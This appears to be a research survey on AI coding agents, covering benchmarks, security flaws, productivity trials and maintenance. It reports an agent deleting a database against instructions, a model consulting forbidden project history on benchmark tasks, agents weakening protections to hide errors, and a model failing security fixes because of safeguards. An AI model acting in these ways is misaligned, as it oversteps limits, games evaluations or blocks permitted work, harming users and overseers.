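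OpenAI counted it as a fault when tests checked for requirements missing from the task description, while Cognition hides some requirements on purpose. For example, if the description covers a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, a thorough agent should find and fix both. This is much closer to real work, where nobody writes everything down, and the test is fair as long as a competent newcomer could work out the requirement from the code. The LOG_WARNING task is a borderline case because its description doesn't specify how to print a long warning, and some maintainers would probably merge Claude's version and tidy it up themselves.

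FrontierCode's standard may be higher than that of everyday practice. In 80 percent of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found mistakes in the originals. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that had already been merged. FrontierCode has no similar human score, so nobody can say whether a score of 49.1 percent means work half as good as a professional's or considerably closer.

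### Code in real projects

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Unlike in benchmarks, people could ask for changes, try again or throw the result away. Maintainers merged about 84 percent of the pull requests, and a little over half of the merged ones needed no further changes.

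That figure is far above anything in METR's study, but the two results don't conflict. The higher figure comes from developers working with agents on jobs the developers chose, often refactoring, documentation and tests. The developers also discarded the agents' worst attempts before submitting anything, and they could respond to objections.

Other studies have looked for faults in the code itself. In December 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that did not. The tool flagged about 1.7 times as many issues per pull request in the AI group, including more logic errors and more untidy code.

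The direction of the result is believable for the tools of 2025, but the 1.7 ratio is not a reliable measure of how much worse AI code is. An issue raised by an automated reviewer is not a confirmed defect, and a larger pull request gives the reviewer more code to flag. People may also use AI for different tasks, or use it more when they don't know a project well, in which case some of the faults are due to the person or the task. CodeRabbit also profits from worry about code quality. It assumed that pull requests without signs of AI were human work. Some surely weren't, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

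GitClear, which sells software for measuring programmers' work, examined 211 million changed lines of code from 2020 to 2024. Copied and pasted lines rose from about 8 to about 12 percent of the total, while lines that developers had moved, usually to reorganise or reuse existing code, fell from about a quarter to under a tenth. Developers also rewrote more of their new code within two weeks. The timing fits the spread of AI assistants, which readily write a new function when the project already has one. But GitClear did not know which lines came from AI, and software companies changed in many other ways in those years, including through large layoffs. The data also predate Claude Code.

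*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), the best-designed of these studies, matched open-source projects that had adopted the Cursor editor with similar projects that had not, and measured how each group changed after the adoption date. In the Cursor projects, the code's complexity and the number of automated warnings about it both rose and stayed higher. Comparing each project with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between teams. It can't rule out that teams adopt Cursor just as they begin something large and complicated, and the tools covered are again from 2024 and 2025.

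### What a better score leaves unmeasured

Models are quickly getting better at single changes. Within version 1.0 of FrontierCode, one new model raised the best score on the hardest 100 tasks by 12 points, and a smaller share of the remaining complaints about the best models is that the code doesn't work. A maintainer who receives a small, well-described fix from a late-2026 agent can reasonably expect it to need less repair than the fixes METR's maintainers reviewed. How much less is unknown, because those maintainers have not judged the newer models under the same conditions.

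A model that produces acceptable work half the time on difficult tasks does not halve the reviewer's job, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance which half is acceptable. Test results are not enough to tell, since METR's rejected changes also passed their tests. Someone still has to review the work or find a check that catches more problems than the tests do. Detecting security flaws requires separate tests.

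There is least evidence about what happens to a project after hundreds of such changes. METR and Cognition both judge one change at a time. A busy maintainer may well accept one extra copy of a function, but once there are 50, a developer who finds a bug in the function has to fix it in 50 places and may miss some. GitClear's counts and the Cursor study suggest that this kind of clutter was building up before agents became common. Newer agents might add to it faster because they write much more code, or they might reduce it, since they can now do the tedious reorganisation that people put off. Scores for single pull requests can't show which is happening.

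## Is the code secure?

AI-written code often works but contains security flaws, at least on tasks that researchers chose because people had previously made security mistakes on them. On one such benchmark, the best model as of September 2026 wrote working, secure code for 37 percent of the tasks, compared with 6 percent for a leading model from mid-2025. In a separate study of 200 live applications written almost entirely by AI, 91 percent had at least one exploitable flaw. However, few studies compare AI with human programmers on the same work, and the newest models are also good at finding flaws.

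### Why using a program doesn't test its security

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the program's owner didn't intend, such as read another customer's records. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to build a page that shows customers their past orders. The owner logs in as a customer and sees the right orders. If the program never checks who is requesting the page, a stranger can see the same orders, but nothing on the owner's screen looks wrong. Users run into most bugs and complain about them, but a vulnerability may go unnoticed for years until someone looks for it.

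The owner is also unlikely to ask for a protection they have never heard of. An experienced web programmer knows that the server must check whether each request for private data is authorized. Someone without that knowledge may ask only for "a page that shows past orders", and an agent can build that page without the check. Ordinary tests often miss this problem too, because people write them to confirm that the program does what it should and seldom test what an attacker could do.

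### Working code that fails the security tests

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. The researchers first released it in December 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Each task is based on a feature that a human programmer wrote with a vulnerability, which the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. One set of tests checks that the feature works, and another checks that the old vulnerability has not come back. The researchers reviewed the security tests by hand so that a secure solution with a different design could still pass.

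The study covered 12 combinations of a model and an agent program. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the open-source program SWE-agent, produced working solutions for 57 percent of the tasks, but solutions that were both working and secure for only 11.8 percent, so nearly four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. No combination produced working, secure code for more than 12.9 percent of the tasks.

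One task was to write a function that checks passwords in the Django web framework. The secure version takes about the same time whether or not there is a usable password to compare. Claude's version returned immediately when there was none, and the difference in timing could help an outsider work out which usernames exist. Claude's version still accepted correct passwords and rejected wrong ones, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the flaw.

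These agents had already received a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger warnings with Claude 4 Sonnet. When they told the model which type of weakness to avoid, secure solutions rose from 22 to 28, while working ones fell from 106 to 103. When they had it first choose the likely weaknesses from a list, it produced 27 secure solutions but only 93 working ones. The gains of five or six secure solutions could partly be chance, and most of the working code was still vulnerable even when the model was told which type of weakness to avoid.

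Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, has repeatedly tested models on its own set of 80 coding tasks. In the roughly three years to late 2025, models became much better at writing working code, but that code became little more secure overall. The exceptions in *October GenAI Report* (2025) were GPT-5 Mini, which passed 72 percent of the security checks, and GPT-5, which passed 70 percent. Models from Anthropic, Google, Qwen and xAI stayed between 50 and 59 percent. These scores aren't comparable with those on SusVibes because the tasks are different, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

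### Newer models are more secure, but not secure

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, has run newer models on the SusVibes tasks. Its April 2026 article *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) concluded that agents were "not getting better at writing safe code", but that was out of date by September. The table combines results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with later ones from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026).

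| Model and agent program | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The last column shows that the newest models write secure code more often partly because more of their code works and partly because more of the working code is safe. More than half of the working code was still vulnerable, although Endor Labs had told the agents to follow good security practice.

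Small differences between these scores mean little, because the original fixes are public and agents can copy or remember them. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the project's history on 163 of 200 tasks, despite instructions not to. Endor Labs therefore removes solutions that it judges to be copied or remembered, and a language model decides the suspicious cases. According to *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), this lowered Opus 5 from 46.4 to 32.4 percent and Fable 5.1 from 41.3 to 37.4 percent, which put Fable 5.1 ahead. Endor Labs has also changed its scoring, so the same March run of GPT-5.4 scored 17.3 percent in April and 21.8 percent later. The rise from 6 to 37 percent is too large for such changes to explain.

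A user still can't tell which solutions are secure by running the code. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, 67 of them secure, so somebody would have to check all 156. Haynes estimates the checking would cost about $7,800 at half an hour per solution, compared with $672 to run the model. That estimate assumes people do all the checking and half an hour is enough to spot a subtle flaw.

A broader test from October 2026 had similar results. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages, without mentioning security in the requests. Six models produced working code for 74 to 91 percent of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was also secure for only 25 percent. The test deliberately used difficult cases and did not include Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

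The models did best on protections that are part of careful coding. About a third of their attempts were secure on memory-safety tasks, where a program has to check, for example, that data fits in the space set aside for it. Fewer than 1 percent were secure when the program had to withhold sensitive information that the request had not identified as sensitive. A programmer can often spot a missing memory check in the code, but needs to know who will use the program to decide what each person may see.

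Adding one sentence to each request, asking that the code also be free of plausible vulnerabilities, helped much more than the warnings in SusVibes. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for secure code from 24.7 to 46.2 percent and lowered its score for working code by only 1.5 points. Two other models gained about 16 points each in security with no drop in working code, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly improved. The warnings in SusVibes may have helped less partly because its agents had a general security reminder from the start. The sentence is worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but even with it, more than half of the tasks remained unsolved or insecure.

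Training can also make a model's code more secure. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on tasks where both had produced working code. The smaller model was less than half as likely to plan or test for the relevant risk. Training it only on examples of secure solutions did not reliably make its code safer. Wang and colleagues got better results by also training it to predict risks and write security tests, and then giving it hints about its own attempts. On 78 SusVibes tasks with types of weakness absent from its training, it solved 19 percent securely, up from 8 percent, and produced working code for 38 percent, up from 21 percent. Security therefore doesn't have to come at the expense of function, although 19 percent is still low.

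### Two hundred applications on the public internet

Benchmarks measure how agents handle known traps, but not how often the resulting flaws reach real users. Deng, Fan and Meng studied this in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (June 2026). They searched the code-hosting site GitHub for traces left by Claude Code and the app-building service Lovable, such as a settings folder or an author tag. They kept projects in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90 percent of both the commits and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, nearly all for the web. The median application had about 8,250 lines of code and a commit history spanning about eight days.

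Deng and colleagues randomly picked 200 of the 984 web applications that were live on the internet. Two AI agents, each using two sets of security instructions, examined every application and produced 11,150 reports. After removing duplicates and flaws that AI had not introduced, the researchers had 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent then looked for a way to exploit each flaw and tried harmless probes on the live site. Two researchers independently reviewed the 1,287 flaws that remained and counted only those that both judged exploitable.

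The reviewers confirmed 1,186 flaws. Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one flaw, and the median affected application had six. The reviewers rated 18 percent of the flaws critical and 47 percent high in severity. The most common problem, found in 64 percent of the applications, was broken access control, which means the program lets people see or do things they should not. To check the method, two outside researchers examined 20 of the projects without seeing the earlier reports, and they found nothing the main audit had missed.

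The 91 percent figure is good evidence about this group of applications, but it has limits. The 90 percent rule establishes who wrote the code but not whether anyone read it, so some of the applications may not be vibe-coded in the narrow sense. The sample also leaves out projects with private code or made with other tools. And the figure covers flaws that an attacker could exploit, not attacks that have happened.

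Deng and colleagues traced more than half of the flaws to protections that the user had not asked for and the agent had not added. Others arose as the project changed. In one application, the agent left a note to add password checking later but never added it, so the login page accepted users without checking their passwords. In other cases, an agent got rid of an error message by weakening the protection that had caused it, which would look like a successful fix to a user who judges by results.

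To see what might prevent such flaws, the researchers took 70 of them, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked GPT-5.6 models to do the same job again. The table shows how often the flaw came back, with 210 runs in each row.

| What the researchers changed | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Nothing: a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6 Terra | 26% |
| Asked for code ready for production | 11% |
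| Added a ready-made set of security instructions | 12% |
| Asked the agent to review its own changes | 24% |
| Gave detailed technical instructions | 46% |
| Used the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% |

The researchers chose jobs on which an agent had already failed once, and the original agent might also have done better on a second attempt. The first row therefore doesn't show that newer models avoid three quarters of the flaws that older ones introduced. The comparisons between rows are more useful. Detailed instructions seem to have backfired because the agent followed them more literally and used its own judgement less, which suggests that people should not specify technical details they don't understand.

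In about a fifth of the runs in which the flaw came back, the agent had recognised the danger but left the flaw in. It often added a warning or a comment instead of fixing it, which is little use to somebody who doesn't read the code.

### Exposed data and a deleted database

In May 2025, 170 of 1,645 applications built with Lovable had an access-control flaw that would let anyone reach personal information. The official vulnerability record, which Deng and colleagues cite, attributes the flaw to inadequate database rules about which records each visitor may see. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The share of affected applications, about 10 percent, is much lower than Deng and colleagues' 91 percent because it counts only one kind of problem, whereas they looked for every kind they could find.

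In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. He had explicitly told it not to make any changes. No attacker was involved, and a careful review of the finished code would not have prevented the deletion, because it happened while the agent was working. It is safer to give an agent no access to live data it has no reason to change, since it may not follow an instruction to leave the data alone.

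The platform can also have security flaws. In December 2025 the security researcher Etizaz Mohsin discovered a flaw in Orchids, another vibe-coding platform, and in February 2026 he demonstrated it to a BBC reporter. Users can't fix such a flaw by asking for more secure code, because the flaw is in the service they use to build the application.

Some of the applications in the 2026 audit handled very sensitive information. Deng and colleagues found that a live platform for healthcare providers, which they do not name, was exposing a large amount of customer information because of broken access control. They also found a flaw that could have given an attacker full control of the server.

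### Would people have done better?

None of the main results above shows that AI writes less secure code than people do. Zhao and colleagues chose only features that a human programmer had first written with a vulnerability, so the original human score on SusVibes is zero by design. Deng and colleagues had no matching group of hand-built applications. They give industry figures for comparison, but warn that those come from different kinds of software and detection methods.

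It is also hard to decide whose work vibe-coded applications should be compared with. A professional team would probably have caught many of the flaws in the live applications before release. A beginner working without AI might have written something just as insecure, but more likely would not have finished an application. Vibe coding could therefore put many more insecure applications online even if each one is no worse than what a beginner would have written alone.

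Counts of published vulnerabilities have a similar problem. Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar recorded a steep rise in flaws linked to AI tools in early 2026. The rise could mean AI-written code had become less secure, but the count would also grow if programmers used AI for more of their code or if more people were searching for flaws. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to know how much of the code AI had written and how many flaws appeared in a similar amount of human-written code.

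### Models that find the flaws

The same models that leave vulnerabilities in their own code can find subtle ones when asked. Datasette, Simon Willison's open-source tool for publishing and exploring databases, is older than today's coding agents. In September 2026, after Sevban Dönmez reported some security issues, Willison and Alex Garcia audited it with Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The models helped find "some very subtle bugs" (Willison, 2026), and the pair released fixes for the stable and test versions.

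Willison and Garcia spent almost a week producing and reviewing the fixes. For most of the issues, one of them created automated tests that exposed the problem, and the other then produced the fix. Because two people and agents running different models had looked at each of these issues, a mistaken fix was less likely to go unnoticed than if one person had asked one agent to write both the fix and its test. The audit is a single case, reported by the people who did it, and nobody knows how many flaws remain. It also depended on two experienced programmers who could judge the models' findings.

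Using several models makes sense because they don't all make the same mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, at least one of the six models wrote a secure solution for 44 percent of the tasks, compared with 25 percent for the best single model. But somebody would still have to identify the secure solution, and all six models failed on the other 56 percent. The models are most likely to share a weakness on those tasks, although a model that leaves out a protection while writing code may still detect the omission when asked to review the code.

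Models also report flaws that aren't real or can't be exploited. After removing duplicates, Deng and colleagues confirmed only 56 percent of the remaining possible flaws. AI-written reports have become a burden for the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. A beginner who asks a model for a security audit may get a long list of problems and be unable to tell which ones matter.

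Safeguards against misuse can also hinder security work, because a request to find a vulnerability looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or the program's owner. The web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026) tested models on coding tasks, including one worded like a security report. Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at that task, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the report.

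## What does delegation save, and what does it cost in understanding?

Delegating code to AI probably now saves most programmers time, but nobody has reliably measured how much. In the best-known trial, from early 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed they had been faster. A follow-up pointed to a modest saving, but so many developers avoided working without AI that the comparison became unreliable. In small experiments, people who had AI write the code usually understood it less well, although those who asked the AI for explanations learned much more.

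### Slower with AI, and sure of the opposite

For several years, the most quoted figure on AI and programming speed came from GitHub researchers, who found that developers with Copilot finished a task 55 percent faster. The experiment had 95 participants, who each built a web server, according to *Vibe Coding: Practice, Performance, Productivity, and Risk* (2026). Becker, Rush and colleagues objected in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that the web server was a very basic program, unlike most software work and probably similar to much of the code the models had learned from.

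For their own trial, at METR, they recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed bugs and features they wanted to work on anyway, and completed 246 of these tasks, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers had to define the task before the toss, so they could not make AI look productive by splitting the same work into more pieces. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

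Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside economists predicted a cut of 39 percent, and outside machine-learning researchers predicted 38 percent. The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how AI would affect their speed.

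Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Some also found that the work took less effort with AI, which may be one reason it felt quicker.

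Becker and colleagues think the developers' expertise contributed to the slowdown. The developers already knew their projects well, which averaged over a million lines of code, and the AI lacked much of their unwritten knowledge. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better. The projects also had demanding standards, like those that led maintainers to reject so much AI-written code in METR's merge study. Becker and colleagues say that people starting a new project or working in unfamiliar code might well save time, and that better models could speed up even these developers.

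The trial tested tools that are now old. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant who had worked on the LessWrong forum's software wrote that later models needed far less guidance than those available during the trial.

### Why the follow-up could not settle it

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and published the results in February 2026. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks, and newer agents such as Claude Code and Codex were widely used by then. In the table, a negative number means tasks took less time with AI. The last column gives the confidence interval, roughly the range of true values consistent with the data.

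| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned for the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 who joined for the second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so even at face value the results don't rule out a small slowdown. METR also considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

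Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10 percent of the time on six of them and 60 percent on the other four. The average saving across all ten is 30 percent, but if the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of 10 percent.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who did other work while an agent ran found it hard to say how long either task had taken. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

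METR believes the true saving was probably larger than its estimates. That is likely, given how much the tools had improved, but part of the argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up most, and the developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI sped them up at all. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials in which it chooses the tasks or assigns each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI.

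### Speed, value and other measurements

METR also tried to estimate savings in an exploratory study without a control group. A METR researcher collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff had run in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. By this measure, Claude Code made the staff between 1.5 and 13 times faster on the tasks where they used it. The researcher called this a soft upper bound and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

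Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed can increase more than value because people take on extra tasks that AI has made quicker. For example, a researcher might now build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon even though the project may hardly need one.

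METR doubts that even the lower figures are accurate. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. In May 2026, METR similarly judged that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

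Time saved is also a poor measure for work that a person could not have done before. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 45 percent described doing familiar work faster, and 37 percent described work they had been unable to do. These are self-reports, but they suggest a benefit that METR's first trial could not detect, because it included only tasks that experts already knew how to do.

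### Why faster writing may not mean faster delivery

Writing code is only part of delivering software. Somebody also has to find out what users need, understand the existing program, test the change, review it and release it. Let w be the share of the original time that goes on writing, k the number of times faster that writing becomes, and v the extra time for checking, as a share of the original total. The new total, as a share of the old one, is:

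T = (1 − w) + w/k + v

Suppose writing takes 30 percent of the time and becomes five times faster, while checking AI-written code adds 10 percent of the original total. Then T = 0.70 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.86, so a job that took 100 hours now takes 86. The programmer's writing time falls from 30 hours to 6, which feels dramatic, but the customer's job takes only 14 percent less time. Even if the model wrote the code instantly, the job would still take 80 hours. If the extra checking took 24 hours instead of 10, delegation would save no time.

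The team could finish in 76 hours by skipping the extra checks, but by the earlier formula, more defects would then escape. In a weekend prototype, however, writing the code may be 80 percent of the work, and the owner may not check it at all. Writing the code five times faster then cuts the total time to 36 percent of the original, so vibe coders and professional teams can have very different experiences with the same tool.

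The example is pessimistic in one respect, because agents can also help people understand and test existing code. But some delays, such as waiting for a busy colleague to review a change, don't depend on how fast anybody works. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled a similar limit on AI research. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed ceiling. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusions.

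Data from real organisations are mixed. *Vibe Coding: Practice, Performance, Productivity, and Risk* cites the 2024 survey by DORA, a research programme on software delivery. The survey found that most people expected AI to make individuals more productive, but that organisations' delivery speed and stability were already getting worse.

The software company Fin, formerly Intercom, is a more recent and more encouraging case. Charity Majors reports in *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time* (June 2026) that Fin tripled its merged pull requests per person in nine months, though going from idea to release became only 39 percent faster. Fin also reduced downtime by 35 percent and cut its backlog of product defects by more than half. Code quality declined for 18 months before it provisionally began to improve. The figures come from the company's chief technology officer, who had challenged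 his staff to double their productivity. Majors attributes the success partly to Fin's unusually strong engineering habits.

### Twice the code to maintain

A team that delivers more code also has more maintenance to do, such as fixing bugs and updating outside components. In May 2026 the software consultant James Shore argued in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* that this extra work can cancel out the gain. He assumes that each month of programming creates ten days of maintenance in the following year and five days in every year after that. Under these assumptions, a team spends more than half its time on maintenance after about two and a half years.

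The future maintenance that a month of work creates is the amount of code multiplied by the effort needed to maintain each unit. If an agent doubles both, the maintenance burden quadruples. If it doubles only the amount of code, the burden doubles. To keep the burden level, a team that doubles its output has to halve the maintenance effort per unit, and a team that triples its output has to cut it to a third.

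Shore modelled a team that adopts an agent after three years. If the agent doubles output and each unit of output needs twice as much maintenance, the team's progress on new features returns to its old rate after about five months. If maintenance per unit stays the same, the gain lasts 19 months. Giving up the agent would not undo the slowdown, because the team would still have to maintain the extra code.

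These periods are less alarming than they sound, because Shore compares the team with its own speed on the day it adopted the agent, and a team without AI would also have slowed down since then. In his model with unchanged maintenance costs, the team using AI stays ahead of the team without it for several years and delivers more features during that time. Shore admits that the maintenance costs are guesses. His experience also comes largely from startups that hired him after their teams had slowed down, so he may have seen an unusual amount of badly maintained software.

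In Applied Cartography's *Just aim the cannon correctly* (2026), Justin Duke, who runs the newsletter service Buttondown, accepts Shore's diagnosis but rejects the conclusion that the tools are harmful overall. He suggests scoring routine jobs by how annoying they are. Opening a pull request might earn a point for every click and for every ten seconds spent waiting for tests, plus ten for each manual check. The team can then use its agents to improve the jobs with the highest scores. Duke says that most of his AI-assisted work in 2026 went into this kind of improvement, with an "outsized" return, though he gives no figures. He sees a danger in using agents only to add features, which they do easily and almost always recommend.

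Agents can also do the maintenance. If they make it s times faster, the burden becomes the amount of code times the original maintenance time per unit, divided by s, so doubled output is sustainable if maintenance also becomes twice as fast. Shore acknowledges this possibility in a postscript. The software developer Laurie Voss goes further in an essay that Willison quoted in September 2026, arguing that the costs of reviewing, fixing and operating software are falling as the cost of writing it has. Voss's assumption that they will fall just as far is a prediction.

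A more radical reply is that nobody needs to maintain code they can cheaply replace. Majors, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote in June 2026 that lines of code had become "disposable and regenerable" almost overnight. For example, Jarred Sumner used Claude agents to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in a different programming language in about 11 days. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. But Sumner could trust the result largely because Bun already had a test suite with a million checks that did not depend on the old code. A team with no separate record of what its code should do can't replace it as safely.

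### What people learn when AI writes the code

Maintaining or replacing software requires someone who understands what it does. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects that understanding when the material is new. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

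The group with AI scored about 50 percent on the quiz, and the group without it scored about 65 percent. (Anthropic, which supported the research, gives 67 percent for the group without AI in its summary.) The AI group was not significantly faster, at about 23 minutes against 25, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four people without it ran out of time.

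The gap in scores between people with and without AI was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them themselves. People who had been coding for seven years or more also scored lower with AI.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the participants who had AI into six groups.

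| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
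| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts did as well as those without AI, in slightly less time. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or better at learning, so a programmer who copies their habits may not get the same scores.

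Shen and Tamkin found no slowdown among programmers using AI, and they measured what people learned about one library in about an hour, not their general ability. Their paper therefore doesn't show that AI makes programmers slower or dumber, although Sean Goedecke observed in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating it as proof of both. The participants used a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more, because agents let people finish with even less thought.

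In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a game like noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Some worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The students then answered questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to add three features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

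Students with the agent built more accurate websites in less time but scored much lower on the questions. Beginners with the agent produced websites as good as those of more skilled students but understood them less well, so a teacher could not have told the two groups apart from the finished work alone. Students who pasted in the instructions and accepted every change tended to understand least. Students still preferred working with the agent.

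The agent group did slightly better at adding features, but only because they started with more complete websites. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. This result bears more directly on Shore's worry about maintenance than the quiz scores do. Some quiz questions tested little more than memory, such as which functions were in the code, which a programmer at work can look up. The agent group also did worse on questions about what a piece of code was for, but showed no clear deficit on questions about what would happen if the code changed.

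Neither experiment shows whether people can find a fault in code months after delegating it, which is what a professional team most needs to know. The participants also used models that are now old.

### Shared understanding in a team

A team can lose its understanding of a program even if each member asks good questions. In Ronacher (2026), in *The Tower Keeps Rising*|

The programmer Armin Ronacher argues that friction used to prevent this. If he wanted to change a colleague's storage system, he usually had to read the code, ask questions and perhaps talk to another team that relied on it. This was slow, but it let both sides find out whether they still agreed about how the system worked and why.

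With agents, one developer can add a new login method, another can add a cache that keeps copies of data for faster access, and a third can rebuild the database. Each change may be reasonable, but none of them has to talk to the others or learn the code they are changing. Agents also don't feel the frustration that helps people notice when a design has become too complicated. Ronacher compares the result to the Tower of Babel, except that building continues after the workers stop understanding one another.

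One reply is that programming has always advanced by hiding detail. Few Python programmers could explain the machine instructions that run, and nobody thinks they should stop using Python. Perhaps English descriptions are the next level up, and the code beneath them will matter as little as machine instructions do now. Willison made a related point in August 2026, when he wrote that reading every line has never been the most effective way to validate a change. In his view, what matters is that developers can give clear instructions and confidently verify the result.

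Giving an agent a request in English is only partly like programming in Python. A programming language has documented rules, and the same program should behave the same way each time it is translated into machine instructions. An agent can write two different programs from the same request because the request leaves many decisions open. Those decisions may include who can see a customer's data or what happens when a payment fails, which the team needs to know.

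Willison's point is stronger, but it concerns whether a change works. Tests can confirm that the login, the cache and the database all work even if nobody on the team knows why the system is designed as it is. Teams could preserve that knowledge in other ways, for example by discussing designs before agents start work. Ronacher offers no measurements, so it is unclear how often teams lose their shared understanding or how much that harms them.

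### Why enthusiasts and sceptics each have a point

Majors, who co-founded the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, thinks enthusiasts and sceptics are both responding to real threats. Enthusiasts have seen some teams make large gains and fear that companies that wait may go out of business. Sceptics see engineers releasing code faster than anyone can read it, in systems that nobody fully understands. They expect less reliable products, lost knowledge and exhausted staff who have to deal with failures at night.

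Both sides can keep finding evidence for their view because delegation often benefits some people and creates problems for others. Majors describes a conference talk, a composite of several real ones, in which the speaker boasted of finishing a year's worth of rewriting in a few weeks. The speaker's colleagues called the same projects a horror show, and some teams were still cleaning up months later. The speaker may not have known this. Engineers who hear such claims while cleaning up stop believing even the true ones.

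Majors wants people to report successes and their downsides in the same place, and to ask the software's maintainers what they would need before releasing code without reading it. They might need better tests, or a trial on a part of the system where failures do little harm. Their answers would at least turn the argument into a list of work to do. But Majors is writing for capable teams whose members trust one another. One reader replied that many programmers also fear for their jobs and their sense of being valued, and that better tests would not ease those fears.

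## How reliable is research done with little supervision?

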